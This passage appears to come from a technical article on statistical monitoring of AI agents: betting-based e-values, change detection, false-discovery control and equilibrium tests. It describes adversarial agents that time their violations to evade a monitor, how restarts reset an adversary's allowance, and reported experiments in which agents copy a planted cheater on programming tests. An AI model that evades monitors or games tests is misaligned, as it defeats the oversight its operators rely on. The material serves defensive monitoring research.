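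Estimating a single success rate this way requires the rate to stay fixed, so Ameur and colleagues assume that the agent does not change and that tasks are drawn independently. Testing a limit on the next step does not require these assumptions.

Audits correct the judge's errors only to the extent that the human labels are accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that comparing a judge with fallible reviewers measures its agreement with them, not its accuracy. If reviewers wrongly report a violation on 0.2% of clean steps, even an agent that never commits a violation will appear to exceed a 0.1% limit.

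### Agents that work against the monitor

The delay formula assumes that a bad agent misbehaves at a steady rate. An agent that tries to avoid detection, or a person who influences it, can vary that rate. The false alarm guarantee still holds because it concerns only good agents and does not require independent steps. It remains uncertain how much harm an adversary can do before the alarm.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves a limit for a monitor that permanently stops the agent at the first alarm. The run lasts at most H steps, and a good agent has at most a probability p₀ of a violation at each step, given the past. The monitor splits its money equally among H bets, on violation rates spread evenly between p₀ and 1. If H is at least 8, then on every possible run

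violations − p₀ × (steps taken) ≤ √(½H(log(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀))) + 1.

The square root arises because the evidence grows roughly with the square of the number of excess violations. If there are x more violations than expected after t steps, the money on the bet closest to the observed rate has grown by a factor of roughly exp(2x²/t) or more. That bet started with 1/H of the money, so if no alarm has sounded, 2x²/t is less than about log(H/α), and x is less than about √(½t log(H/α)). The other terms allow for the gaps between the bets and for the violation that sets off the alarm.

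With p₀ = 10% and α = 5%, the bound gives:

| Maximum steps | Violations expected at the 10% limit | Maximum excess | Excess per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 23 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 270 | 2.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 3,100 | 0.31% |

The monitor therefore prevents an adversary from exceeding the limit by a constant margin forever, but the total possible excess still grows with the length of the deployment. The bound is also useless for limiting disasters, because with p₀ at 1 in 10,000 and a run of 10,000 steps, it allows about 3,500 disasters beyond the one expected at that limit.

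A monitor with only one bet has no such square-root limit. For example, the bet on 30% catches at most 33% of agents with a steady 15% flag rate, as calculated earlier. Over 10,000 steps, the average excess is at least 335 flags, and it grows in proportion to run length.

Singh also tested the monitor on simulated banking tasks, against an adversary that knew the monitor's rule and could see its current evidence. Without monitoring, runs of 24 tasks averaged 12.00 violations. The monitor with many bets reduced the average to 3.81, and a monitor with one bet reduced it to 4.71. Neither raised an alarm in 48 control runs without an adversary. The monitor with many bets stopped most of the attacked runs early, so the agent completed only 12.21 tasks on average. The violation rate per task fell from 50% to 31%, and the rest of the reduction came from the agent completing fewer tasks.

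The bound holds only if every violation is recorded correctly and an alarm permanently stops the agent. If the team restarts the agent after each alarm and resets the wealth to 1, an adversary gets the same allowance after every restart.

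## What changes when many agents are watched for a long time?

A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate raises about 100 false alarms a day if it checks 10,000 good trajectories. It meets its guarantee on every trajectory, but someone has to investigate each alarm. A team that runs many agents for a long time may therefore prefer to limit something other than the error rate per trajectory.

| Guarantee | What it limits | False alarms with 10,000 good trajectories a day |
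|---|---|---|
| Per trajectory, 1% | The probability of an alarm on each good trajectory | Up to about 100 a day |
| Lifetime, 5% | The probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm | Probably none, ever |
| Average run length, 10,000 trajectories | How soon, on average, a false alarm comes | About one a day at most |
| False discovery rate, 5% | The expected share of alarms that are false | About 5 for every 95 correct alarms |

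A lifetime guarantee has to cover every trajectory, and a single year at this volume contains 3.65 million. Dividing a 5% false-alarm limit equally among them allows each a 1 in 73 million chance of a false alarm. A threshold calibrated on past trajectories would need about 73 million good ones to meet that limit. A betting monitor only has to raise its alarm level from a wealth of 20 to 73 million. Because wealth multiplies from step to step, catching an agent flagged on 30% of steps, when the limit is 10%, then takes about 118 steps instead of 20.

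### Why old evidence delays an alarm

A team may also want to know when an agent that has behaved well for months starts behaving badly, for example after an unannounced model update. A single test martingale is poorly suited to this because it loses wealth while the agent behaves well.

Suppose an agent completes 100 runs a day, and a classifier flags 10% of them, the highest rate allowed. With the usual bet on 30%, the gambler's wealth typically shrinks by 11% per run. After 90 days it is around 10⁻⁴⁵⁵. If the flag rate then jumps to 30%, the wealth takes about 6,800 runs, or 68 days, to reach 20. A gambler who started on the day of the change would reach 20 in about 20 runs.

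A learned bet avoids most of the loss, but an estimate based on the whole record would have risen only from 10% to 10.2% after 75 runs at the new rate.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which dates from the 1960s, solves this by starting a new gambler with a fresh stake of 1 before every run and adding up all their wealth. The gamblers from months ago are nearly broke, but one of them always starts on the day of the change. The total is easy to update:

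new total = (old total + 1) × factor for the latest run.

For the sequence flag, flag, clean, flag, the gamblers' total wealth after each result is 3, 12, 10.1 and then 33.3. A related procedure, CUSUM, tracks only the richest gambler, whose wealth is 3, 9, 7 and then 21.

### Average run length

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends both procedures to any bets that are fair or unfavourable given the past, so the data need not be independent. An e-detector is a nonnegative running statistic. Under the null hypothesis, its expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of observations by then. The Shiryaev–Roberts total qualifies because the gamblers put in 1 per run and none can expect a profit.

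If the alarm sounds when the total reaches b, the total at that moment is at least b, and its expected value is at most the expected number of runs until the alarm. The average wait for a false alarm, known as the average run length, is therefore at least b runs. An alarm level of 20 guarantees an average wait of only 20 runs. At 100 runs a day, a level of 100,000 guarantees an average wait of 1,000 days. It still detects the jump to 30% in about 75 runs, less than a day, however long the agent behaved well beforehand. The WATCH experiments that required an average of 20,000 observations before a false alarm used this kind of guarantee.

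The drawback is that a false alarm becomes certain in the long run. Eleven flags in a row raise the total above 100,000 from any starting point, and an agent with an independent 10% chance of a flag on each run will eventually produce such a streak.

An average can also hide early false alarms. A monitor that raises an alarm on the first run half of the time, and otherwise waits 200,000 runs, has an average run length of about 100,000. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) proves that e-detectors rule this out, because their probability of a false alarm within the first t runs is at most t/b. If b is 100,000, that probability is at most 5% over the first 5,000 runs, or 50 days.

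Shin and colleagues also explain how to recover the lifetime guarantee by giving the gamblers stakes that add up to at most 1. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, suggest a stake of 1/(j(j + 1)) for the gambler who starts at run j. After 90 good days, the newest stake is about 1 in 81 million, and growing it to 20 takes about 138 runs. That is 63 more runs than detection takes when the guarantee is an average run length of 100,000. After ten good years, detection would take about 186 runs.

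The extra delay matters more when the change is small. If the flag rate rises from 10% to 12% after 90 days, and the gamblers bet on 12%, detection takes about 100 days with the lifetime guarantee and 55 without it.

Simpler methods do badly over long periods. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares ways to detect changes in a language model used as a judge. A rolling significance test, which the paper describes as the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A classical change detector with a calibrated threshold raised few false alarms, but when the judge became slightly more lenient, it detected the change in only 8% and 40% of cases. An e-process detected the changes and stayed within its false alarm limit without calibration data.

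### Combining evidence from several agents

As in the method of mixtures, the average of several e-values is an e-value no matter how they depend on each other. To multiply them, the e-values must be independent, or each must have an expected value of at most 1 given the ones before it, as successive bets on one agent do.

Suppose ten agents read the same web page, and the classifier flags all of them or none. The product of their ten factors has a 10% chance of being 3¹⁰ = 59,049, so a monitor with an alarm level of 20 would have a 10% false alarm rate after one step. The average of the factors in that case is only 3, which is below the alarm level.

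Averaging wealth across ten agents slows detection when only one misbehaves. If the other nine have lost nearly all their wealth, the bad agent's wealth must reach 200 before the average reaches 20. That takes about 34 steps, instead of the 20 it would take for the bad agent's wealth alone to reach 20. Multiplying is more powerful where it is allowed. *E-values* (2019) proves that when independent e-values are all at least 1, no valid way of combining them can give more than their product.

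### Limiting the share of false alarms

A combined e-value can show that something is wrong in the group, but it does not identify the agents responsible. The e-BH procedure, which Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced, selects agents while limiting the false discovery rate. It ranks the K e-values from largest to smallest and finds the lowest-ranked one that meets this condition:

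e-value at rank r ≥ K / (αr).

It then flags that agent and every agent ranked above it. With five agents and α = 5%, the calculation might look like this:

| Rank | E-value | Required at this rank | Meets it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | Yes |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| 3 | 30 | 33.3 | No |
| 4 | 26 | 25 | Yes |
| 5 | 8 | 20 | No |

The fourth agent meets its requirement, so e-BH flags the top four, including the third. If the fourth e-value were 24, e-BH would flag only the top two.

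*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives a short proof that e-BH keeps the expected share of false flags at or below α. If e-BH flags R of the K agents, each flagged agent has an e-value of at least K/(αR). For each good agent among them, 1/R is therefore at most α/K times its e-value. Summing over these agents shows that the share of false flags is at most α/K times the sum of all the good agents' e-values. There are at most K good agents, and each one's e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected share is at most α.

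The proof makes no assumption about how the agents depend on each other, but the older Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which uses p-values, needs one. *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) notes that without such an assumption, the procedure's error can grow by a factor of about log K. With 1,000 agents, the exact worst-case factor is about 7.5, which raises a 5% limit to 37%.

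The e-BH procedure addresses the problem in the earlier example, where 80 of 10,000 trajectories were bad and only 11% of alarms were correct. To flag 80 trajectories with a false discovery rate of 5%, e-BH needs each to reach a wealth of at least 2,500. An agent with a 30% flag rate typically takes about 51 steps to reach that level, instead of 20, so shorter runs would be missed. The 5% limit applies to the average share of false alarms, so the share on a given day can be higher.

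If 1,000 agents each have a separate monitor with an average run length of 1,000 days, together the monitors could raise about one false alarm a day. If two agents change in a month, about 30 of the 32 alarms are false. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) makes the general point that average run length controls the number of false alarms in a period, but not the proportion of alarms that are false.

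Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that a monitoring method with a finite average run length cannot limit the false discovery rate at every stopping time. If no agent ever changes, a team that waits for the first alarm will eventually get a false one. They therefore let the permitted error grow with the expected monitoring time. To keep the false discovery rate at or below q for any report within H runs, their method applies e-BH to the e-detectors with α = q/H.

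For 1,000 agents, 3,000 runs each and q = 5%, if only one agent has changed, it needs a total of 60 million, which takes about 117 runs at a 30% flag rate. If ten agents have changed, each needs 6 million, which takes about 102 runs. In simulations with 100 streams, the method found more of the changed streams than a CUSUM method adjusted for repeated looks, and reported them sooner.

All of this requires each agent's evidence to be valid given the data from every agent. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives an example where this fails. One stream is a series of coin flips, and a second stream reveals each flip one step early. An observer of both streams can keep betting on the first and stop just before a losing flip. The average wealth at stopping is then above 1, as it was when an operator used the raw data to decide when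 to stop a conformal test.

The same could happen if one agent writes a plan that another carries out. Setting each agent's limit given all the agents' records avoids the problem. Otherwise, applying the discounts described earlier to the peak wealth restores validity but somewhat reduces power.

### Agents that copy each other

Vaid measured how strongly agents can influence one another in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one programming problem over five rounds and saw the previous code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 honest ones. On the first of two problems, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This gap could partly reflect circumstances that neighbours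 share, because Vaid planted only the first cheater. However, the experiments described earlier, which controlled what agents saw, also point to copying.

The strength of this influence varies greatly. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. When honest agents posted warnings, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. The networks all used one OpenAI model. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A team therefore has to measure the influence in its own system.

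Calibration on past trajectories is unreliable in such a network because copying breaks exchangeability, both between earlier and later runs and between agents next to a cheater and agents far away. If honest agents' scores also rise together, their false alarms will cluster. In the extreme case, either every agent in a network triggers a false alarm or none does. With 39 networks of 256 agents and a 1% daily false alarm rate, the average is still about 100 false alarms a day, but about two days in three have none and the others have at least 256.

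One remedy is to treat a whole network as one case, provided each network starts afresh and shares nothing with the others. Limiting the chance of any false alarm in a network to 5%, with 95% confidence, then requires 59 good networks, or more than 15,000 agents' runs.

A betting monitor can use the links between agents by betting more heavily on an agent whose neighbour has just cheated. It may do this as long as a good agent's chance of being flagged stays within its limit in that situation too.

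### Testing whether agents play an equilibrium

A group's behaviour can also drift from what its designers expected without any agent breaking a rule. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) tests the null hypothesis that the players of a repeated game are in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own behaviour.

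The test places a separate bet for each player and each alternative action. Let X be the player's actual payoff minus the payoff from the alternative, with all payoffs between 0 and 1. Each bet multiplies its wealth by 1 − λX, so its wealth grows when the alternative would have given a higher payoff. In equilibrium, X is at least 0 on average, so the bet is fair or unfavourable. With m bets, the test raises an alarm when the wealth of any bet reaches m/α.

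In a game with two players and two actions each, the test wrongly rejected equilibrium in 3 of 300 simulations (1%), below the 20% limit. The rate was this low partly because the bets were small. With a bet size λ of 0.4 instead of 0.05, it was 15.3%.

A larger simulation had 20 players of rock-paper-scissors, five of whom played rock 60% of the time. With a 20% error limit, the basic test took an average of 2,025 rounds to raise an alarm, and e-BH took 1,248. Using the first 50 rounds to pick the ten most promising of the 60 bets reduced the average to 802 rounds.

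The test mostly flagged the 15 players who were still choosing evenly. Always playing paper would have gained each of them about 0.053 per round, compared with 0.042 for the players who favoured rock. The test detected that the players were no longer in equilibrium, but it didn't identify which players had caused the change. Equilibrium also doesn't imply good behaviour. If an automatic check accepts cheating, then cheating may be every agent's best choice, and a swarm of cheating agents could pass the test.

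The test also assumes that each round's actions are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which fails when agents learn, and that the monitor has the payoffs of the actions not taken. For games whose situation changes from round to round, Gauthier and colleagues instead test whether an agent follows an approved policy. The bet is the likelihood ratio between a suspected policy and the approved one. This test doesn't need those payoffs and remains valid when agents react to each other, but the monitor must have the approved policy's action probabilities. In a simulated football game, halving the size of a deviation made detection take about four times as long.
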